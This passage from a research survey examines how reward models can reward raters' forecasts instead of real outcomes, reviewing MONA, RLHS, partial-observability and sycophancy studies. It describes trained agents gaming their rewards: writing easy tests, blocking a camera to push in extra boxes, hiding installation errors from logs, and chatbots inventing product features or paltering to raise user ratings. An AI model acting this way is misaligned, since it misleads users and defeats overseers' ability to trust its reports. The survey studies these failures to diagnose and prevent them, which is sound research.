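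Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with $\ln S$ as the potential, so each reward is a change in the potential. Shaping normally leaves the best policies unchanged because it adds a neutral term to a true reward. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because without checked answers there is no true reward to add the term to. If the potential returned to 0 at the end, every solution would have the same total reward and the policy would have nothing to learn. Instead, the potential keeps its final value, so the policy is trained on the network's forecast of success. How well this works depends on how accurate the forecast stays as the policy changes.

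It stayed accurate enough in their tests. Without checked answers, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% using an ordinary PRM trained on the same Monte Carlo labels and 76.0% using PURE. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved 13, while the one trained with the ordinary PRM solved 3. When checked answers were added, the first model solved 10, so differences of a few problems on AIME mean little. The ordinary PRM's score rose quickly during training as its policy filled solutions with repeated text.

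Zhang and colleagues also tested the formula by keeping the same network and rewarding each step with $1 - h(t)$ instead of the logarithm. Accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 71.4%. Both rewards used the same forecasts at the start of training, so the difference came from how the forecasts were added up.

The sign of the rewards is only part of the explanation. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also makes every reward negative, but that version failed too, producing very short responses. The version that used $1 - h(t)$ as the reward also produced short responses, although positive rewards should favour long ones. Conditional reward modeling probably avoids this problem because its training includes the final result of every solution, so the network learns that some apparently harmless solutions end badly.

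These experiments suggest that using a forecast as a reward is dangerous mainly when the policy can collect that reward repeatedly. A forecast can be a good training signal if it counts only once, either at the end or as a change in the forecast. The evidence is limited to mathematics, where the forecasts come from actual success rates, not people's beliefs.

### Foresight from the overseer, short sight in the training

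Scores that contain forecasts speed up learning. Cheng and colleagues found that training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training on correct answers in about 30% of the training steps, although those scores were judgments of correctness. The learned advantage also sped up learning in the gridworld tests by Knox and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues point to research that explains hunger and play as rewards that evolved for useful steps because such rewards help an animal learn sooner.

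A forecast is also the right reward when the agent looks only one step ahead. An example is an agent in the three-state environment that ignores everything after the next state and picks the action whose next state has the higher expected score.

| Score | Agent looks one step ahead | Agent maximizes the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward (0, −1, 20) | stays in the common state, earns 0 | always moves, earns 1.12 |
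| Value (0, 16.8, 18.9) | always moves, earns 1.12 | stays at the milestone, earns −1 |

With value as the score, the short-sighted agent leaves the common state because the milestone scores higher, then leaves the milestone because the goal scores higher still. It therefore learns the best policy, while the long-run agent learns the worst one from the same score. With intrinsic reward the results are reversed, because the short-sighted agent considers only the immediate loss from moving to the milestone and never leaves the common state. A developer therefore can't judge a score without knowing how far ahead the agent is trained to look.

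Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this deliberately in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). An overseer judges each action by how well it is likely to turn out. Training rewards the action with that approval plus any immediate reward, and passes no credit back from later steps. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the agent has no incentive to set up a later reward that the overseer didn't approve of.

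In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both steps when the code passed, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, and the quality of its code suffered. With MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on whether the overseer approved of them, and the model didn't learn to make them easy. In another experiment, an agent had to push a single box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push in more. With MONA, it pushed in one box and didn't block the camera.

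This works only if the approval is a real forecast. If the overseer waits to see what happened and then approves whatever led to a high score, the approval again depends on the later payoff, which restores the incentive to arrange that payoff.

MONA also limits the agent to plans whose early steps look good to the overseer. In the three-state environment, an overseer who doesn't know that the milestone leads to the goal would see only the milestone's penalty and disapprove. The agent would then stay in the common state and earn 0, whereas an agent trained on the true long-run reward would find the goal without help. Farquhar and colleagues accept a lower reward in exchange for behaviour that people can foresee. This seems worthwhile when the long-run reward is unreliable, but not when developers can check the final result, as they can in mathematics.

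Most chat training is already short-sighted in this sense because it handles one reply at a time. If developers reuse a chat reward model to train an agent and add up its scores over a long task, they move from the harmless column of the table to the harmful one without changing the reward model. But looking only one step ahead doesn't protect against a wrong forecast, and a single reply can be enough to make a rater's forecast wrong.

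## Overoptimization when the AI can raise the rater's forecast

A policy that waits at a milestone collects the same score again and again. A chatbot can also change the score, because the rater's forecast depends partly on what the chatbot says. Rewarding only changes in the forecast doesn't prevent this, since a convincing false claim changes the forecast.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

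In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation that has just ended. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K screens, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The foresight value averages this benefit over the user's own beliefs, $b$:

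$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value averages it over the predictions $P$ of a world model, a system that simulates what happens next:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Both values depend on $z$, because a misled user makes worse choices. The foresight value also depends on $z$ through the outcomes the user expects, and a chatbot can raise those expectations without improving anything else.

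Suppose a shopper needs an 8K screen and no television in the shop has one. Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. If the chatbot admits that nothing is suitable, the shopper leaves and gets 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has an 8K screen, and the shopper believes this with probability $q$, the shopper expects a score of $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ from buying it. That is 0.2 when $q$ is 0.6 and 0.9 when $q$ is 0.95. More confident wording or an invented specification can raise $q$, but buying the set still scores −1.

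When $q$ is 0.95, a rater who follows the usual choice formula prefers the false reply 71% of the time before the outcome and 27% of the time after.

Hindsight removes the rater's forecast only for the consequences the rater has seen. For example, a rating given on the day a television arrives still includes a forecast of how long it will last. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see $N$ steps of consequences, later events can change the comparison by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 18 for $N = 0$, 2.2 for $N = 20$ and 0.09 for $N = 50$.

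### Raters who see only part of what happened

Two papers from 2024 studied a closely related problem, in which raters are wrong about what has already happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failed installation.

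In an invented version, a successful installation is worth 5, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the program 0. The installation works half the time. A rater who thinks silence means a hidden failure 10% of the time values silence at −0.6.

| Policy | True average | Average in the rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0 | 0 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.2 |

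Training on this rater's estimates teaches the agent to hide errors. But a rater who suspects a hidden failure 90% of the time values silence at −5.4, so the agent no longer gains by hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem follows from a short calculation. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average that the rater would estimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

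where $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Suppose training finds a policy with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$. Then $E^+ - E^-$ must also be higher. Either the rater overestimates more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates less at a cost in real performance, which they call overjustification. An agent overjustifies if it prints long logs that nobody wants to read because a suspicious rater would take silence as a sign of failure.

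The problem depends on raters not adjusting to the policy. Lang and colleagues point out that if a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Shoppers who have lost money may learn to distrust a chatbot, but a rater who never learns the outcomes has little reason to. In toy versions of the installation task, correctly modelling what the rater could see led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training failed. This method requires knowing the rater's beliefs, a difficulty that Lang and Forré later tried to address by modelling beliefs about separate features. The 2024 analysis doesn't cover AIs that report their own results to the rater, such as an investment assistant that announces false gains.

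Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in people. They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but correctness hardly changed. Evaluators also accepted more wrong output, measured on problems that the models got wrong both before and after training:

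| Task and source of the reward | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers about the stories. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

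A later check of the code makes these results much weaker evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reward model never received the story. The policy received a version so short that GPT-4o judged about 87% of the questions no longer answerable. Neither network could learn much about correctness, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, though the original paper doesn't mention it.

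Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both networks the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other experiments. People did accept more wrong answers from the original models, but that result applies to training with a reward model that can't check the answer.

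### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Shoppers are in that position because they can't inspect a television until it arrives. Liang and colleagues built simulated settings for shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses. Each conversation involves three options, each with a price and eight features, such as screen resolution, pasta freshness or certification. The chatbot has a table that lists each feature as present, absent or not specified. The user, who can't see the table, has one absolute requirement and usually wants the lowest price.

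A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a user who talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy and chose which chatbot had given better service. For foresight labels, it chose before seeing the outcome, and for hindsight labels, it chose after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train chatbots with seven or eight billion parameters. They tried PPO, which trains a reward model and then optimizes against it, and DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

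The smaller chatbot gave these results for shopping, on scales from −1 to 1:

| Method and labels | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, foresight | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With foresight labels, satisfaction climbed throughout training while utility fell, and users would have done better to buy nothing. Under PPO, the gap between satisfaction and utility was 1.68 with foresight labels and 0.23 with hindsight labels, which are given after the outcome. For the larger chatbot in the restaurant and course settings, foresight labels also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight labels raised utility. Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes made-up answers, the larger chatbot's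 accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after foresight training and rose to 58% after hindsight training.

A follow-up shows how the trained chatbots raised users' expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took the cheapest product in each shop and changed only what the chatbot knew about the feature the user wanted. They then counted how often the chatbot claimed that the product had it:

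| What the chatbot's table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot's table supported 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, the table supported only 39%. This is not much better than the one third that the chatbot would reach by always claiming the feature, since the three cases were equally common.

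Liang and colleagues asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the product and measured the probabilities of its answers. Those probabilities had changed less than its claims to users had, so confusion about the facts doesn't fully explain the claims. Fact-checking the replies would catch many of these claims, but it would miss harm from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering was associated with a 0.49-point loss in utility before training and a 0.89-point loss afterwards, more than any other tactic they measured. On a wider set of assistant tasks without the same incentive, paltering became only 8 percentage points more common, compared with 58 points in the shop.

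### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. They assigned half the participants to the chatbot trained on foresight labels and half to the one trained on hindsight labels. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read replies generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

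| Measure | Chatbot trained on foresight | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first rating would think the chatbots were equally good. That rating had no significant correlation with utility for the chatbot trained on foresight. People also believed the false claims and bought the wrong products, so the harm wasn't limited to simulated users.

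The study has no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from foresight training worsening the advice and how much from hindsight training improving it. The purchases were also imaginary, and people spending their own money might check a specification before they buy.

### Using the change in rating as a measurement

The same person rates the same conversation before and after learning the outcome, so a change in the rating mostly reflects a correction to their forecast. The average rating dropped by 1.09 for the chatbot trained on foresight and rose by 0.02 for the other chatbot. A similar test for a reward model is to edit a text so that it states the outcome and check whether the score changes.

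However, the average drop measures only excess optimism. Suppose half of all purchases turn out well, and raters who care about the result give a 5 after a good outcome and a 1 after a bad one.

| Rater | Rating before | Average drop | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts correctly | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Believes every sale will go well | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Rates only politeness | 4 | 0 | 0 |

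The first rater's score is entirely a forecast, yet the average drop is zero. So the near-zero change for the chatbot trained on hindsight means that people's forecasts were right on average, not that they had stopped forecasting. A developer should also report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and use conversations whose outcomes aren't obvious in advance, because ratings don't change when everyone expected the outcome.

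Training labels are usually comparisons, so it also helps to measure how often raters change which reply they prefer once they know both outcomes. To test a finished reward model, the developer can group conversations by hindsight rating and check whether the model's score still rises with the foresight rating within each group. If it does, the model is rewarding expectations that didn't match the outcomes.

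People might also change a rating because someone asks them again, or blame an assistant for bad luck after sound advice. Asking a randomly chosen group to rate again before they learn anything new would measure the first effect. Averaging ratings over good and bad outcomes of the same advice would reduce the second.

User ratings of a released assistant suggest that approval can fall when people discover a bad outcome. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their personal decisions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having been misled after acting on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted. It was still above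 average when users had adopted a false belief.

This is weaker evidence than two ratings from one person, because the groups contain different conversations and the classifier often recognized harm by users' expressions of regret, which would naturally come with a thumbs down. But the last group shows a limit of any hindsight rating, which is that it doesn't fall if people never find out they were wrong.

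Immediate and later measures can also differ even when nobody made a mistaken forecast. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations but not their longer-term wellbeing. A good mood is a real benefit while it lasts, so the lack of a later benefit doesn't prove that anyone had predicted one.

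### When the simulated outcomes are wrong

The remedy depends on showing raters an outcome, not just a decision. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to sell to simulated customers, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Buyers decide before they know whether the product is good, so rewarding sales still rewards raising the buyer's forecast.

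The outcome shown to raters also has to include whatever the chatbot might leave out. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at \$770 and \$950. The chatbot trained on hindsight told the shopper that only the \$950 one did. That purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, but a buyer who learns only about the purchased product has no reason to complain, because it has adjustable racks. Showing raters the other options as well would expose the omission.

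The labels came from a language model, which may not judge as people do. Liang and colleagues checked its choices against the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they matched every time. But if the true rate of agreement were 75%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about 6% of the time. In a much larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 simulated users against 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, pushed back less on errors and gave higher ratings. Higher ratings don't affect comparisons between replies if every reply gets the same boost, but a rater that believes chatbots too readily would exaggerate how much a chatbot gains by lying.

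The chatbot's words can raise the shopper's belief, but they can't raise the world model's error rate as long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation. In the shop where no television has an 8K screen, suppose the simulator wrongly reports that a purchase was suitable with probability $e$. The false claim then has an average simulated benefit of $e - (1-e) = 2e - 1$, which is the earlier formula with the simulator's error rate in place of the shopper's belief. With $e = 0.2$, the false claim averages −0.6, so honesty still scores higher, at 0. The false claim scores higher only if $e$ is above one half.

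The simulator's errors are rarely the same for every product, though. If it wrongly approves unsuitable televisions from one brand 80% of the time, claiming that they are suitable earns an average reward of 0.6, and training will teach the chatbot to recommend that brand. If the simulator is too pessimistic about a product, the chatbot will learn to advise people against a good purchase. The chatbot's replies can't cause new errors in the simulator, but a policy that tries enough replies can find existing ones. If the same language model supplies both the advice and the simulated outcomes, both may contain the same factual error, and the outcome will then confirm the bad advice.

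Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the seven-billion-parameter chatbot's own base model. With PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for foresight labels. So the method tolerates some simulator error, at least in a shop where a table of eight features determines every outcome. The policies were small, and a more capable one might find errors that these missed.

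Optimizing a model against a simulator can make the simulator less reliable over time. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model learns to propose AI research, and a simulator predicts the results. After 96 training steps, a simulator that had kept receiving real results ranked pairs of proposals correctly 61% of the time, while the original simulator was right on 46% of the same pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A shop could correct its simulator similarly by comparing simulated outcomes with actual returns throughout training. Advice about leaving a job or a partner is much harder to check, because the results may take years and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

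## Evidence from reward models in use

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a released chat reward model scores outcomes or raters' expectations of them. Such a test would separately vary the stated outcome, the real prospects and the cues that raters notice, as in the example of the Monday train. Nobody seems to have estimated β, the degree of conflation that Marklund and colleagues define, for a chat model either.

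Most of the published evidence comes from tests of cues, such as confident wording, length and agreement with the user. This evidence is less direct, because a score can rise with a cue for several reasons. OpenAI's account of an update it withdrew in 2025 is weaker still, because the company had changed several things at once. Almost all the tests use reward models that anyone can download, while deployed chatbots often rely on much larger and sometimes private ones, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out.

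### Stated confidence

The closest test changes only how confident a reply claims to be. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one reply in each pair as better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached a random rating to each reply, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low. They could then compare versions of the same reply that differed only in the rating.

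| Reply | If the score is intrinsic reward | If it is correct value | If it is the rater's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better one of the pair | Little difference | High confidence scores higher | High confidence scores higher | High confidence scores higher |
| Worse one of the pair | Little difference | Low confidence scores higher | High confidence scores higher | High confidence scores higher |

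The predictions differ for the worse reply. A user who sees a low confidence rating is less likely to rely on that reply, so a model that forecasts outcomes correctly should favour the low rating. A rater who can't check the reply may take a high rating as a good sign whether the reply is good or bad. All the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high confidence to varying degrees. When the researchers gave the worse reply a high rating and the better reply a low one, the models picked the worse reply much more often than they had without ratings. The effect persisted without the added instruction but was smaller.

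This fits the rater's forecast best, but the link to actual raters is weak. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the raters behind these models probably judged very few of them. The networks must have generalized from something else, perhaps from confident wording, or from what the underlying language model had learned about ratings in general, since a "2 out of 10" under a reply looks much like a bad review.

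*One Bias After Another* tests ordinary hedging on five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For questions with known answers, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others plain. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

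This result alone doesn't rule out that the network was estimating value, because a network that can't detect a wrong answer can't predict that hedging will help. The researchers got a more informative result when they removed the hedging direction from the hidden state. A model then scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers above direct ones where it had ranked them wrongly. The original score therefore seems to have combined a general bonus for directness with some information about whether the answer was right, which the bonus had obscured.

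The bonus could still come from either a forecast or a penalty for hedging. Nobody seems to have checked whether it shrinks in these models once the text confirms the answer.

Leng and colleagues also proposed a repair. Let $y_c$ be the reply that raters chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The repair trains an existing reward model further with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big[\hat r(y_c,\text{high})-\hat r(y_c,\text{low})\big]-\log\sigma\big[\hat r(y_r,\text{low})-\hat r(y_r,\text{high})\big]$$

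where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. It teaches the network to reward high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. An eight-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the repaired model had a smaller gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics, by 6.44 points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. But the loss takes the raters' choice as the standard of quality. If raters chose a convincing false reply, the repair would teach the network to reward confidence in it.

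### Length

A long reply can look thorough, so raters might expect better results from it. A developer should check that a reward model gives a bonus for length before asking whether the bonus reflects that expectation. Reber and colleagues applied their double-rewrite method to several of the top models on RewardBench and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short replies suggested. They conclude that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

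Eight randomly chosen examples in their paper show why the two methods disagree, though they are too few to estimate the effect. The texts are answers from an online forum, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared with each other. One original had no capital letters. It gained 0.038 when GPT-4o lengthened it but lost only 0.007 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from tidier writing.

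The same caution applies to their results on sentiment. In one example, a rewrite meant to make a reply less positive changed "able to" into "unable to" in a statement about a criminal justice degree. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The first rewrite changed a fact as well as the tone, and rewriting twice can't correct for this because the second rewrite reverses both changes.

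Efforts to remove length bias have also created the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, using correct answers averaging 171 words, wrong answers averaging 184, and padded correct answers averaging 477. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but often picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long replies, did worse when the correct answer was padded. A preference that reverses after such curation more likely reflects the choice of training data than a stable expectation among raters.

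### Jargon, vagueness and agreement

Unlike the cue tests so far, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge the edited replies. The researchers used double rewrites to make replies longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, vaguer or more agreeable. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority judgment with the scores of four reward models trained on the same public preference data.

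For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. For lists, they disagreed on only about 15%. On average across the features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

None of the three readings of a score explains the results for jargon and vagueness well. If people reading the same pairs don't favour the vaguer reply, its higher score reflects neither their taste nor their forecast, and vagueness is unlikely to improve the outcome. The reward model has probably learned a pattern from its training data. People's liking for lists does carry over to the score, but we can't tell from these judgments whether people enjoy lists or expect a well-organized reply to be more useful.

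A small imbalance in the labels could produce a large disagreement of this kind. In a sample of the training data, people chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. If jargon were the only difference, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn that into a score gap of $\ln(0.544/0.456) \approx 0.18$. Other differences between replies would usually outweigh this gap, but in an edited pair where everything else is equal, a bonus of 0.18 decides the comparison every time. The share of pairs in which the reply with the cue scores higher is therefore a poor measure of how much the cue matters, and researchers should also report the size of the gap. Even a small bonus can matter in training if a policy can get it on every reply.

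Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the edited reply loses. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well on RewardBench as before. This training teaches the network to ignore particular cues, but it would not remove a forecast based on some other cue.

Agreement with the user is harder to interpret because agreeing is often right. If users' claims are correct 80% of the time and raters check them perfectly, raters will prefer the agreeing reply four times out of five. A network that can't check the claims will learn a bonus for agreement of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which is a reasonable forecast on average but wrong whenever the user is mistaken. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) raises the possibility that a dataset full of valid claims can reward validation for good reasons and still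 teach a broad link between agreement and reward.

The same paper finds that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than people often assume. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, two public preference datasets, chosen replies were only modestly more agreeable than rejected ones. In Community Alignment, where people choose among four replies, the chosen reply was the single most agreeable in only 5.3% of cases. Random choice would give 25% if every set had a single most agreeable reply, though ties would lower that figure.

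The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured agreeable replies about as often as people did, which was roughly 50% of the time. Three commercial chat models used as judges favoured them about 75–85% of the time. Agreement can therefore raise a reply's score even when no human rater has made a mistake.

A better test would hold the tone fixed and vary whether the user's claim is true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* compares the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, but warns that if the agreeing replies average higher, their encouraging style may be part of the reason. *One Bias After Another* reports that deleting one direction from the hidden state did not remove the preference for agreement, although the same method had worked for hedging. This result is consistent with the network treating agreement differently depending on context, but it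 doesn't show whether that context includes the truth of the claim.

### Where scores depart from the labels

A reward model's scores can also disagree with the labels it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied 160,800 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train assistants to be helpful and harmless. They compared two small OpenAssistant reward models, only one of which had been trained on these pairs, and asked GPT-4 Turbo which reply in each pair was more helpful or harmless.

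| Order of the scores without this training | Order with this training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicts it | Matches the label | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicts it | Contradicts it | 18% | 34% |
| Matches the label | Contradicts it | 8% | 47% |

(The last column covers only pairs where GPT-4 Turbo preferred one reply. It saw no difference in 73% of all pairs.)

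The trained model therefore contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs. This may not be a fault, because people choose differently when two replies are nearly equal, and no single score can match all of them. Where both models contradicted the label, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with them. The raters may have been wrong in those cases, or language models may share an error about what is helpful. Finding out what happened to people who acted on each reply would help to decide between these explanations, and the disputed pairs would be an efficient place to collect hindsight ratings.

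Revel and colleagues also measured how much 19 features contributed to the scores. With other features held constant, the model trained on the pairs scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text, while the other model scored it 0.85 points lower. Training changed what the score rewarded, but as with the safety-related features in SARM, the numbers don't show whether raters disliked harmful text itself or expected harm from it.

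When another model rewrote a sample of the pairs in a different tone, agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features checked, only positivity had a significant effect. For example, the odds of a new mismatch rose by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive. This is a small effect in an old model with 435 million parameters.

### What the base model contributes

Some differences in reward model scores come from neither raters' tastes nor their forecasts. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten released reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A one-word answer to that question has few consequences for a rater to forecast, so the scan mainly shows other influences on the score.

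Of two reward models from one developer, the one built on Google's Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about agency and authority, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about communion (warmth and connection to others) and sanctity. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models also slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives.

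Common words also tended to score higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, common words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for "greatest thing ever" and in eight for "worst thing ever". They suspect that the base model's word probabilities influenced the reward.

They also compared the scores with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that asks people to rank things, people and ideas. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another, so the models share preferences that the visitors don't. The visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups appear often in unsafe or rejected training examples, so the models learned to penalize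 the terms themselves. Such a penalty would predict which conversations raters reject without being a considered forecast or a judgment of the group.

The visitors weren't a representative sample, and single words are unusual inputs for a chat reward model. Still, these results suggest a control for any test of forecasts. A developer can train two reward models on the same labels, starting from different base models. A response to confidence is more likely to come from the labels if it appears in both reward models, and from the base model if it appears in only one.

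### Solutions without their questions

Reward models trained on correct answers let researchers study the problem without human forecasts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four models that score mathematical solutions. They removed the question, replaced it with another problem's question or changed its numbers, then measured how the scores changed. They also used the scores to pick the best of several answers.

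| Source of the answers | No reward model | Original question | Question removed | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| 1-billion-parameter general model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

(The figures are average accuracy on four benchmarks.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models score a solution on whether it is internally consistent, not on whether it solves the problem. The small loss from removing the question supports this, since no one can know whether an answer is right without knowing the question. But a written solution often repeats the relevant facts, so a good forecaster could reconstruct much of the question. And when the question was replaced with one from another problem, the reward models' picks were little or no better than an answer chosen without a reward model,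 so the models were clearly using the question when they had one.

Changing the question's numbers is closer to a test of correct value, because it usually makes the old solution wrong. This changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on grade-school problems. A model that scores correct value would produce this result, but so could one that detects the mismatched numbers without working out the answer.

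A harder test would change the question without creating an obvious mismatch with the solution. In the earlier jacket problem, a solution that takes 20% off \$80 and answers \$64 is wrong if the question asks for the price before a 20% discount, but right if it asks for the price after a further 20% discount. Both questions contain the same numbers, so the score should change if it depends on correctness, but not if it depends only on whether the numbers match.

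### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

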